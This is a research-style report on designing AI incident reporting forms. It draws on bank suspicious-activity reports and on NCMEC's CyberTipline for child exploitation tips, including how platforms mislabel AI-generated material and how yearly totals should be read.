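# Designing AI incident report formats that investigators and researchers can use

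## What an incident report is for and who reads it

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, came close to causing it, or helped someone who wanted to cause it. Companies, banks, users, victims and journalists write these reports, and police, regulators, security teams, AI developers and the keepers of public databases read them. Most people who report an incident fill in a form. The form's designer determines much of what readers will find by deciding which fields are required, which answers can be chosen, and who may see the report. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have used similar forms for decades, but they are new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim of RAND, 2026) identifies only China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted reporting mandates specific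 to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

### One fraud, two readers

In February 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of a chief financial officer. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, later cited the case in an alert to banks. Suppose the worker's employer files a report.

A detective reading the report wants to know which accounts received the money and when, who set up the call and on which service, and whether anyone kept the invitation or a recording. The detective needs this within hours, because the money gets moved and companies delete logs. A researcher who studies AI fraud has little use for account numbers and can wait months for answers. The researcher wants to know whether this is the same kind of event as a phone call with a cloned voice, whether anyone checked that the video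 was AI-made or only guessed, and whether the case is already in the data.

An incident form can be well made and still serve only one of its readers. A detective can start work from a form that has fields for the receiving account, the time of the transfer and a contact person, plus a large box for the story. But a researcher with ten thousand of these forms has to read every story to find the cases that involved AI, and then guess about the ones where somebody wrote "fake video" or just "impersonation". If the form instead records the year, the country, the type of harm, a loss band and whether AI was involved, the researcher can chart the cases quickly, but the detective has no one to contact.

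A report is actionable when it contains enough for a particular reader to take their next step without going back to the reporter, so the details it needs depend on the reader. A bank's fraud desk needs the account number to freeze an account. A detective needs a meeting identifier and a date to demand logs from the video-call company. An AI developer needs something that ties the fake to an account before it can suspend the user. A researcher needs the facts used in a category's definition to assign the case to that category.

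*AI Incident Collection*, an explainer by Frase and Dixon from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a related tension between "analyzable" data, which is consistent and clearly defined, and "meaningful" data, which has enough context to teach something new. A designer can try to supply both in one long form, but Wei and Heim warn that the burden of filing discourages reporters. For serious events, two reports filed at different times are probably better. Frase and Dixon suggest a fast first report with basic details and a later supplement on root causes, which roughly matches when different readers need each kind of information.

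### Incidents, hazards and misuse

The most widely shared definition comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

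- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

"Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, and financial loss falls under property. The $25 million fraud is therefore an AI incident, even if the software that made the fake face worked as its developers intended.

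An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. If the finance worker had become suspicious and hung up, the call would have been a near miss, and Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

A misuse report is a report that a person used, or tried to use, an AI system to do harm, and it can concern either a hazard or an incident. If staff at an AI company notice a customer practicing an imitation of an executive's face and close the account before the transfer, their report concerns a hazard, but it concerns an incident if they find the practice sessions a week after the transfer.

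The draft ISO standard on incident reporting, which grew out of the OECD's list of fields, defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does. According to slides by its editor (Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*), an incident is an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. Wei and Heim also count near misses. The choice of definition greatly affects the totals. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported events caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Of a hundred such reports, about 18 would count as incidents under the OECD's definition, and all hundred could count under the draft ISO wording. Nobody knows whether AI events split the same way, but a researcher who compares two databases without checking their definitions could easily conclude that one records less safe AI when it only defines incidents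 more broadly. From here on, this report uses "incident" in the OECD's sense, to mean an event in which someone or something came to harm.

### Five reports, two incidents

One event can also produce several reports. In an invented example, Company A loses $6 million to a deepfake call, and the company, its bank, and a member of the public who read about it in a newspaper each file a report. Company B loses $1 million in a separate fraud, and its bank and the video-call provider each file a report. Adding up the loss field across these five reports of two incidents gives (3 × 6) + (2 × 1) = $20 million, but the companies lost a total of $7 million.

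The keeper of an incident database has to recognise which reports describe the same event (deduplication), then write one database entry, or record, for each incident and attach the original reports. Matching reports requires shared details, such as a date, an amount or a receiving account. If a bank enters the date of a transfer and a newspaper reader reporting the same incident enters the date of the article, the dates may differ, and the keeper has to judge whether the reports belong together.

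Duplicate reports are worth keeping, though, because they can add details that the first report lacks. The longer 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects reports of birds and other wildlife hitting aircraft. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in its database and supplied extra information on another 7% that had also come from other sources.

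### What banks learned about boxes and blank space

A reporter fills in a fixed-choice field by picking from a list and a free-text field by writing in an empty box. US banks have filed a highly structured form and a looser one side by side since the 1990s. Comparing the two is useful, although they also differ in what triggers them.

The structured one is the currency transaction report, which has 57 fields. A bank must file it whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if the bank doesn't suspect the customer of anything. Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency. Because the rule is clear, bank software can apply it easily, but criminals can avoid it just as easily by splitting a large sum into deposits below the threshold.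 In 1987 Treasury required banks to add together related transactions from the same day. In 1992 Congress authorised the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects illicit activity.

The suspicious activity report also has fixed-choice fields, but its main part is a narrative. The bank must explain in it who is acting, by what means, when, where, how, and why the bank finds the activity suspicious (ABA Banking Journal, 2019). Frase and Dixon judge this form "messier and harder to use and analyze" than the currency report but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

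They give no figures for that, but FinCEN's deepfake alert is decent evidence. From 2023 into 2024, FinCEN saw a rise in suspicious activity reports that described suspected deepfakes, before it had given banks a label for them. Bank staff had described what they saw, and FinCEN's analysts found the pattern afterwards. Staff could not have recorded those descriptions on a form with fields only for names, addresses and cash amounts.

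FinCEN asked banks to type a fixed key term, "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", into the narrative and a short note field when reporting suspected deepfake fraud. This is a simple and useful method, because investigators still get the full narrative and anyone who wants a count can search for the term. FinCEN keeps a public list of these terms and added one for student aid fraud in July 2026. However, the count depends on bank employees suspecting a deepfake and remembering the term. If it goes up, fraud may have risen, or more bankers may have read the alert.

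GAO found that nearly all of the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports used them and considered them important, so the structured form did not fail. But through FinCEN's search portal, agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023. They also used some fields much more than others. FinCEN had added fields for gender and industry code after police said they would help with searches. Banks entered gender on 77% of forms, yet GAO estimated that about 60% of agencies rarely or never used it, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code. By contrast, 94% used the account number at least occasionally. Designers will get a longer form if they ask readers what they would like than if they check which fields readers use.

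The $10,000 threshold has also affected how banks use the flexible form, the suspicious activity report. In October 2025 US regulators had to tell banks that a transaction near the threshold does not by itself call for a suspicious activity report, according to guidance posted by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025). A Treasury under secretary called the time and money spent on reporting such data about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. By September 2026 Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both forms, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

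### The arithmetic of triage

Excess reports matter because somebody has to triage them, and can make mistakes in deciding which to work on first and which to close.

Five analysts who each read for six hours a day can get through 120 reports a day if each report takes 15 minutes. If 120 arrive and 12 are worth pursuing, the analysts find all 12.

Now the number of poor reports doubles from 108 to 216 a day, while the number of good ones stays at 12. The analysts still read only 120 of the 228 reports that arrive each day. If they cannot tell good reports from poor ones without reading them, they read the same share of the good ones, a little over six a day. After twenty working days, 2,160 reports are unread, including about 114 good ones. The unit finds roughly half as many good reports as before, although just as many are submitted and their quality has not fallen.

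Suppose the form gains a fixed-choice field that lets an analyst recognise half of the poor reports at a glance and close each in one minute. Closing them takes 108 minutes, and the remaining 1,692 minutes cover about 113 of the other 120 reports. The analysts are back to finding about 11 good reports a day, so adding the field helps nearly as much as doubling the staff would. But if reporters fill it in wrongly on three of the 12 good reports, analysts will close those three in a minute each, and nobody will notice because nobody reads closed reports. The analysts will then find fewer than nine good reports a day.

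Real volumes can be far larger. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). At 15 minutes each, reading them all would occupy more than 500 of these imaginary analysts. Police with a suspect can instead search FinCEN's database for a name or an account number, so a useless report there mostly wastes the time of the person who filed it. Police who receive tips from the CyberTipline, the US channel for suspected child sexual exploitation, have to work through a queue, where a useless report takes time from the next one. People searching a database need exact identifiers above all, while people working through a queue also need fields that accurately show how urgent and how well supported each report is.

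### What a form cannot settle

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, pesticides and healthcare, and derived seven dimensions along which such systems differ. The options below are theirs. The last column shows what a designer can do on the form and what requires a law, an agency or a promise.

| Dimension | Options | What a format can do |
|---|---|---|
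| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Very little |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Offer each group its own version |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Separate them with a fixed-choice field |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation (exposure to a hazard), near miss, harm | Separate them with a fixed-choice field |
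| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Nothing |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Leave out the name, or hold it apart |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Carry a label that states who may receive what |

Only two of the seven, the type of incident and how far the risk went, are mainly matters of format, and even for these an institution decides which reports to accept.

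The policy goal causes the most trouble. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, because the two call for opposite choices. A safety researcher wants a field for "what went wrong on our side", but a company that expects a fine will write as little as possible in it, however the field is worded. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings.

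Trust in a reporting system is also hard to reproduce in another industry. US aviation staff report mishaps confidentially to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, the FAA, cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railroad regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 US railroads joined.

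The design of a report form does not settle when a duty to report begins. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, so companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. No field on the form could have captured those cases, because the companies never filled it in. According to Garris, the ISO standard likewise leaves open who must report, to whom, and under what criteria.

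## Why police cannot tell urgent child exploitation tips from the rest

US companies, including AI developers, must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find on their services to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC received 21.3 million tips in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Police can fully investigate only some of the tips that reach them, and they often have little besides the form to help them choose. A badly designed or badly completed form can therefore affect which children they reach.

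### From platform to detective

Suppose someone uploads a well-known abuse image to a photo-sharing service. The service's software computes a short code, or hash, from the image and finds the same hash on a list of known CSAM (a hash match). It then sends NCMEC a tip, often before any employee has looked at the image.

Federal law requires companies to submit tips but lets them decide nearly everything a tip contains. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024) quotes NCMEC's instructions for automated tips, under which everything except the incident's type, date and time is voluntary.

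NCMEC estimates the user's location from the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and other fields. It forwards most foreign tips automatically. US tips usually go to a federal agency or to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which coordinate police work on these crimes in their regions. Tips with files from a known series can reach police within minutes, while others go to an NCMEC analyst first and typically take a few days.

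The task force investigates the tip, passes it to local police or closes it. A detective can get the account holder's name and address with a subpoena, but needs a search warrant from a judge to get messages and files. One task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 tips a year, or about eight every working day.

### Two tips that look alike

Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people about this process in 2023 and early 2024. The interviewees included 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff, eight people with experience in US police work, seven federal officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and foreign police. The team also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process tips.

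About a quarter of the people approached for the study agreed to talk, and these were probably not typical. All the platforms that took part were making some effort to find and report CSAM, whereas Telegram was not searching for it and sent no tips in 2023. All but one of the US police officers interviewed specialised in crimes against children, so the study may understate how hard the work is for an ordinary detective.

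An officer can receive two tips, each about a person who uploaded a single image, and find nothing further behind one and ongoing child abuse behind the other. The officer could not have known from the tips which to investigate first. One tip about a single image led to five arrests, including that of someone who was selling his own son for abuse. One officer said that many big cases came from single-file tips with the lowest priority rating.

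Interviews and individual cases can show that tips that look alike sometimes differ enormously, but not how often this happens. Estimates of the share of task force tips that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. The remaining tips may still have been useful, because police never fully investigated many of them and one arrest can account for dozens of tips.

Even if the form were completed perfectly, some of these pairs would still look alike, because the platform doesn't know the fact that separates them. For example, one uploader's IP address might also turn up on file-sharing networks where people trade CSAM. NCMEC commissioned software to check tips against such data. Its developers finished it in autumn 2020, but NCMEC still had not connected it to its own systems in late 2023. Meanwhile, officers look for names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers.

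### What goes missing from the form

Platforms also leave out information they have. An IP address is most useful to police if it comes from the upload, but one platform at first supplied only the addresses from which the user had logged in. The only IP address in other tips is a ten-year-old one from when the user registered. Police also need the exact time, because internet providers reassign addresses among customers. The form has a field for the time zone, but a former platform employee told the Stanford team that many companies leave it blank because they don't know it matters.

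When a platform reports an image to NCMEC, it can tick "Potential Meme" if people are sharing the image because they find it funny or outrageous. Some of these images legally count as CSAM, although the people sharing them usually mean no harm and the child needs no rescue. If the platform ticks the box, NCMEC labels the tip "informational", and US police can usually ignore it. If the platform leaves the box unticked, an officer has to close the tip by hand. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) gives an example in which closing the tips for three copies of one meme takes 15 minutes. At that rate, an office that receives 300 copies a year spends 25 hours closing them.

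Some platforms never tick the box for memes. Others miss memes that users have altered slightly, because the alteration changes the image's hash. Platforms also sometimes disagree with NCMEC. One kept reporting a meme as CSAM after NCMEC said that it did not classify the meme that way.

The "File Viewed by Company" box causes even more trouble. In full, the question is whether the company viewed the "entire contents of uploaded file". Platforms answer it in incompatible ways:

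| What happened at the platform | What some platforms do with the box |
|---|---|
| A moderator looked at the whole file | Tick it, or leave it blank because nobody has built that step into the reporting process |
| A moderator stopped a video on seeing abuse | Leave it blank and explain in a free-text field |
| Nobody opened the file, but it matches one that somebody reviewed years ago | Tick it |
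| Nobody has looked at this file or a matching one | Leave it blank |

A police officer therefore can't be sure what a tick or a blank means. A fixed-choice field with these four answers would remove most of the ambiguity, but only when platforms filled it in. In 2023, NCMEC sent the task forces 591,917 tips that it considered actionable and that included at least one file. In 40% of them, the platform had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available.

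Some of the most urgent tips are about conversations rather than images. In sextortion, for instance, an offender gets a nude picture from a child and threatens to send it to friends or family unless the child pays or sends more. When the Stanford team visited, the form had no structured field for chat transcripts. A platform could paste the conversation into a general free-text box, where everyone could read it, or attach it as a file, which police might need a warrant to open. Tips about online enticement, the category that includes sextortion, reached 1.4 million in 2025, 158% more than the year before.

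An officer who has the image may still lack the context. A foreign investigator gave the example of an image sent with the words "I am going to do this to your sports team". The same image would need a very different response if the message had said "to a child".

Platforms are also reluctant to write down what they suspect. One company listed the dates of password changes in its tips, and an officer took several changes in a row to mean that the account had been hacked. He still felt obliged to investigate the original owner, and said that one sentence from the platform about a possible hack would have let him put such tips aside. A platform employee who used to be a police officer understood the frustration but would not write that sentence, because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Another platform includes its suspicions in its high-priority tips and repeatedly tells police to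 verify those suspicions. Officers find these tips exceptionally helpful, and sharing suspicions with that warning seems better than leaving them out. Grossman and colleagues also suggest a separate flag for accounts that have probably been hacked.

A field can also become less useful when it is overused. Several officers said they stop their other work for a tip marked high priority, then find a sextortion case whose offender is probably in West Africa. The child needs help quickly, but the officers felt that such cases did not justify the label.

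### How an unopened file leads to a warrant

The "File Viewed by Company" box matters because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government but generally does not bind private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, police may open it without a warrant, since they are only repeating a private search. They may not go further than the company did without a warrant.

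US courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only the company's software has examined. Two federal appeals courts have allowed police to open one without a warrant if its hash matches that of a previously reviewed file. In *Wilson* (2021), a third court required a warrant. *Ackerman* (2016) held that NCMEC is part of the government or its agent, so NCMEC stopped opening files that the platform had not viewed if the tip was going to US police.

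If a platform's software reports a meme and leaves both boxes blank, NCMEC isn't allowed to look at the picture, so it can't label the tip informational and forwards it as possibly actionable. A cautious detective then applies for a warrant, waits for a judge to sign it, and opens the file to find a meme. The detective would have avoided this work if the platform had ticked either box.

None of the officials and officers the Stanford team asked had heard of a judge refusing such a warrant, so the requirement mostly causes delay. Some task forces apply for "batch warrants" that cover hundreds of unrelated tips. Some federal investigators get a warrant even if the platform ticked the box, because they know that certain companies tick it for old hash matches. Those companies have made the box less useful for platforms that tick it carefully.

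Requiring an employee to view every file would settle the legal question, but it would be slow, and the work is harmful. One platform employee also said that each viewing of an image harms the child again. NCMEC has been working on an alternative. Its staff label files that they may lawfully view, and had labelled 77.1 million by the end of 2025. Its software recognises the same files in later tips. In early 2024, NCMEC planned to show police when an unopened file matches one that its staff had already viewed, so that police could view the earlier copy instead of getting a warrant.

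Investigators also used to lose evidence to delays. Platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and many kept it no longer. A tip could spend much of that time in queues at NCMEC, the task force and the local police department, so the platform might have deleted the material before an officer obtained a warrant. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) notes that the REPORT Act of 2024 extended the period to one year and allowed platforms to keep material longer to combat child exploitation. The Act also required platforms to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, but it did not specify what a tip must contain.

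### Why NCMEC gives no written instructions

A federal official told the Stanford team that she wanted platforms to fill in ten standard fields, but that their lawyers invoked the Fourth Amendment whenever she tried to arrange it. NCMEC could presumably fix much of this problem by asking every platform for the same ten fields, but its request could meet the same objection.

The lawyers fear that if the government directs a company's search, a court may treat the company as a government agent. The search would then generally have needed a warrant, and the court could throw out the evidence it produced. Platforms scan for CSAM voluntarily, and a ruling that they do so on the government's behalf could end the scanning and most of the tips that come from it. Courts have repeatedly rejected defendants' claims that platforms act as government agents, so the lawyers may be more cautious than the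 law requires. But one bad ruling could do a lot of damage, and nobody wants to be responsible for it.

NCMEC holds calls with new platforms to explain which report fields are useful. It does not write the advice down because, it told the Stanford team, defence lawyers would present a written guide as NCMEC "advising companies what to report". When the employee who took the call leaves, the platform often loses that knowledge. Federal agencies tell platforms only that more information is better.

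The form has many fields, all of which police or platforms requested, and NCMEC says nobody fills in every one. An engineer at a small company can't tell from the form which five or six fields a detective can't do without. NCMEC staff said that it was "not that hard to know what might be most helpful", but the blank time zone fields suggest that some platforms don't know. One platform said it had asked NCMEC three times how to improve its tips and received no answer.

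Private bodies can speak more freely. In July 2024, the Tech Coalition, an industry group whose cheapest membership costs $10,000 a year, put a guide to filing tips on a free website. NCMEC has also become somewhat more open. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy page, describes what the most useful tips contain:

- details of the user, such as a name, email address, phone number and date of birth
- IP addresses with port numbers, dates and times
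- files that show the nature of the offence or help to identify someone
- enough of any conversation to support the suspicion

NCMEC supports legislation that would require platforms to include certain details in their tips. Some platforms object to the expense of having people review tips that software now sends cheaply. Some of these platforms and privacy advocates also argue that police should have to request this much personal information case by case, with a subpoena or court order. Requiring the details would help detectives, but it would also give police more data about people who turn out to have been hacked or misidentified.

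### Reporting everything is the safe choice

A moderator may find an explicit picture of someone who is probably 22 but could be 17. If the company doesn't report it and the person was 17, the company may have broken the law. At the time of the Stanford interviews, a company could be fined $300,000 for failing to report, and it also risked public backlash. There was no comparable penalty for reporting an adult or a meme, or for submitting an almost empty form, so the rational choice was to send the tip. An employee of a platform new to reporting said, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and then asked the interviewers whether that was right.

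The organizations that receive tips face similar pressures. NCMEC has to make every tip available to police. Police departments fear lawsuits over tips they neglect. Two departments and a state settled one such lawsuit for $10.5 million after six months passed between a tip and the arrest of the abused children's foster parent. Some local departments have since left the task force network, partly to avoid that liability. No interviewee proposed exempting memes from the duty to report, because an exemption might hide a real case, such as an adult sending the meme to a child.

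Platforms that send bad tips face almost no consequence except publicity. Each year, NCMEC names companies whose tips mostly lack the information needed to find the right police force. One company on the list for 2022 had been automatically reporting files that its AI tool mistook for CSAM. NCMEC had emailed the company about the problem, but the emails were worded so kindly that the company didn't realize how serious the problem was. It investigated only after learning that it would be on the list.

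NCMEC's first list named 36 platforms for which at least 90% of tips were not actionable, but 11 of them had sent six tips or fewer. NCMEC now leaves out companies with fewer than 100 tips. Its 2025 list names 12 companies that failed to give an adequate location in more than half of their tips. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, which sent over a million tips from scans of AI training data; Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI; Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software; and X.AI, which develops Grok. The other eight are Box, Grindr, Lightspeed Systems, Padlet, Redgifs, Streamable, Wizz and Zoom.

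In early 2026, NCMEC saw "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI. It did not mention Character Technologies or Invoke AI. The three companies may have improved for reasons other than the list, but the speed of the change suggests they could have supplied better information earlier.

### Hundreds of tips about one suspect

Belgium's federal police once received more than 500 tips about a single offender in five months. This can happen because some platforms send a tip for every attempted upload, so a person who tries to post the same video 60 times can generate 60 tips. If that person uses a virtual private network, which hides their real IP address, the tips may go to several police agencies that don't know the others have received tips about the same person.

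NCMEC tries to keep two agencies from investigating the same case by linking related tips, a process called deconfliction. Since 2021, police have seen links that NCMEC's software finds by comparing email addresses, IP addresses and other identifiers across tips. An analyst checks whether each match is meaningful, because thousands of strangers may have entered the same made-up email address.

In early 2024, the software linked tips only when details matched exactly. In an example by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, a detective spends 30 minutes on a horrific video from "bobthecat4" before realising that a tip about "bobthecat3", sent weeks earlier by another platform, concerned the same person. Software that looks for similar names would have linked the two tips. It would also link some unrelated people with similar usernames, so an analyst would still have to check its results.

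Sextortion gangs are even harder to link by name, because they discard each email address after one use. But they reuse whole sentences in their chats. NCMEC could match those sentences across platforms far more easily if the form had a proper field for chats.

Some officers also can't see the links that NCMEC has already found. NCMEC's Case Management Tool displays them clearly, but in early 2024 only a handful of US task forces used it as their main system. Most used an older program, the ICAC Data System, which as far as Grossman and colleagues could tell does not show links in the same way. The task forces had decent reasons for keeping it, since it also covers cases that did not start with a tip, it helps with reimbursements, and officers know how to use it. All the task forces now have access to NCMEC's tool, though they have not necessarily switched to it.

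Once NCMEC has confirmed that a meme is not actionable, a platform can report many copies of it in one batch, and NCMEC labels the whole batch informational. Shortly before the Stanford team's visit, one viral meme gave NCMEC its first day with a million tips, and staff coped only because software clustered the copies. AI-generated images could prevent this kind of grouping, because a million different fake images would not match one another or any list of known files. Grossman and colleagues judged that NCMEC could not have handled a million such images in one day with the technology it had then.

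### Reading the yearly totals

Bundling tips also changes the statistics. NCMEC labelled about 37% of tips informational in 2021, 51% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. Most of the drop in 2024 came from a change in counting rather than better tips from platforms. That year, NCMEC and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began to bundle certain informational tips, so that many incidents now count as one tip. NCMEC estimates that the informational share would have been 46% without bundling, which means bundling explains about 24 of the 28 percentage points by which the share fell.

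The number of tips that NCMEC thought police could use fell from about 18 million in 2023 to about 16 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is an estimate based on the 4.6 million informational tips, which made up 22% of that year's total. Officers benefit from having fewer useless tips to close, but they did not receive more good ones.

The informational label also covers three different situations. A tip may have no apparent connection to child exploitation, it may contain too little information for NCMEC to identify a police force, or it may contain viral material that people shared as a joke or in outrage. NCMEC knows what the viral material is and has a reason to rank it low. But a tip with too little information could concern a child in danger, and nobody can tell. Some police agencies refuse all informational tips. Separate labels would take little effort and would let police decline viral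 material without also declining tips that lack information.

NCMEC publishes figures for tips that it cannot link to a location. They made up about 4% of all tips from 2021 through 2023, more than 8% of those from companies in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025. Part of that rise comes from bundling, which reduced the total number of tips. If the 4% share held in 2023, the number of tips without a location rose from about 1.4 million that year to about 1.7 million in 2024, a much smaller increase than the doubling of their share. In 2025 it passed 2.1 million.

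The tips that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 contained 61.8 million files. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, so most of the files were duplicates. NCMEC marked about 53,000 tips, or roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC says that in 2025 it referred more than 18.8 million tips to police and designated more than 4.5 million as informational. These add up to more than 23.3 million, about two million more than it received, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. It can send one tip to several agencies, for example if the offender and the victim live in different countries, and it may have counted each referral separately. Until NCMEC confirms this, the informational share for 2025 can't be reliably calculated or compared with earlier years.

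### Meta's tips in a New Mexico court

Meta's Facebook and Instagram sent about 29 million of the 36 million tips that NCMEC received in 2023, so if Meta leaves a box on the form blank, most tips lack that information.

In February 2026, Fallon McNulty, who heads NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified by video to a jury in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reports that McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 that its tips lacked credibility with law enforcement. Meta had reported the same memes "over and over again" and had sent tips about hacked accounts that identified only the original owners, which led police to dead ends. Some of these problems had gone on for years.

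McNulty said that about two-thirds of the task forces had declined to accept Meta's tips because of their quality. Hughes does not specify whether these task forces refused all of the tips or only the informational ones. If they refused them all, they avoided a lot of work but also missed the serious cases among those tips. McNulty described a further "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of tips in 2024, the year the informational share fell steeply.

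Under cross-examination, McNulty confirmed that the law lets providers decide what to include in a tip, and said that NCMEC had seen improvement over the last two years or so. Meta's lawyers had stressed the company's long relationship with NCMEC, which Meta helps to fund. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in 2024 that the company finds and reports more inappropriate content than anyone else in the industry. His claim is consistent with McNulty's testimony, since the company that sends the most tips can also send the most bad ones.

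In March 2026, the jury awarded the state $375 million. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal, and that it was "clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors", according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The jury decided claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), so it did not rule on the quality of Meta's tips. After a second trial in May, the judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The judge also ordered five years of safety measures, including "enhanced reviews of child sexual abuse reports", according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

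### Nobody records which tips mattered

NCMEC has built a structured form where police can record the outcome of a tip. The platform that sent the tip then sees general statistics about its closed cases. Officers rarely use the form because they are overworked and could spend that time on the next case.

Many platforms badly want to know what happens to their tips, though a few employees were content not to know. Staff at one platform had sent about five tips in recent years, checking each by hand, and never heard back about any of them. They found this distressing, especially in one case where they believed nobody else had seen the material. Another platform counts the subpoenas and warrants that arrive after its tips as a rough sign of which ones police are pursuing.

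The missing outcomes are a problem for form designers too, because the evidence for which fields matter is currently mostly what officers remember. With a few thousand tips and their results, a researcher could check whether a ticked "File Viewed by Company" box, an upload address or a match on a file-sharing network predicts that police will find a child in danger. NCMEC could then put the most predictive fields at the top of the form and drop some of the rest.

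NCMEC publishes a collection of news stories about successful tips, which ran to 843 pages for 2023. It is good evidence that tips can lead to arrests, but it leaves out unsuccessful tips, so it can't show how the two kinds differ. Grossman and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample of tips, excluding memes, and following each one to its final outcome.

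## The "Generative AI" checkbox and Amazon's million reports

In October 2023, NCMEC added a checkbox marked "Generative AI" to the tip form so companies could flag images and videos made with AI. Less than two years later, a newspaper headline and a Senate press release described a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Most of the tips behind that claim came from Amazon and did not concern AI-generated images. Nearly all of Amazon's tips turned out to be false alarms.

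### What a tick can mean

NCMEC's instructions for programmers define the box narrowly, as a sign that the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. Companies use it more loosely. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, names four things that a tick can mean:

- an AI system has generated new abuse material
- a user typed a request for such material
- a user tried to upload known CSAM as part of a prompt
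- the company found known CSAM in data it had collected to train an AI model

Generated images and old images found in training data call for different responses. Someone who generates images may have a particular child in mind. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of statistics and advice, reports that more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender had direct access to the child. If a company finds an old image in training data, there may be no suspect, and the most useful step is probably to get the original web page taken down.

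Companies also often leave the box blank when they should tick it. Grossman and Pfefferkorn interviewed 52 people for a May 2025 study of AI-generated CSAM. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says they found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover but don't systematically try to determine whether AI made it, which leaves that work to NCMEC and the police. Pfefferkorn wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) that the platforms were generally confident they could detect such material. The problem therefore seems to lie more in labelling than in detection.

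From 2023 through 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000, about 14 times as many.

### From 485,000 tips to a "flood"

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related tips in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that there had been 485,000 in the first half of that year, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, the second-largest source. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". NCMEC published a more carefully worded blog post that autumn, but it didn't explain what the tips were about either. A press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

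Bloomberg's January 2026 story, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's tips concerned AI-generated material. The tips came from hash matches between data collected for training AI models and known abuse images of real victims.

At least 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related tips in that half-year, or about 78%, involved no AI-generated CSAM. The true share could be higher, because the other 105,000 tips may also include typed requests and old images.

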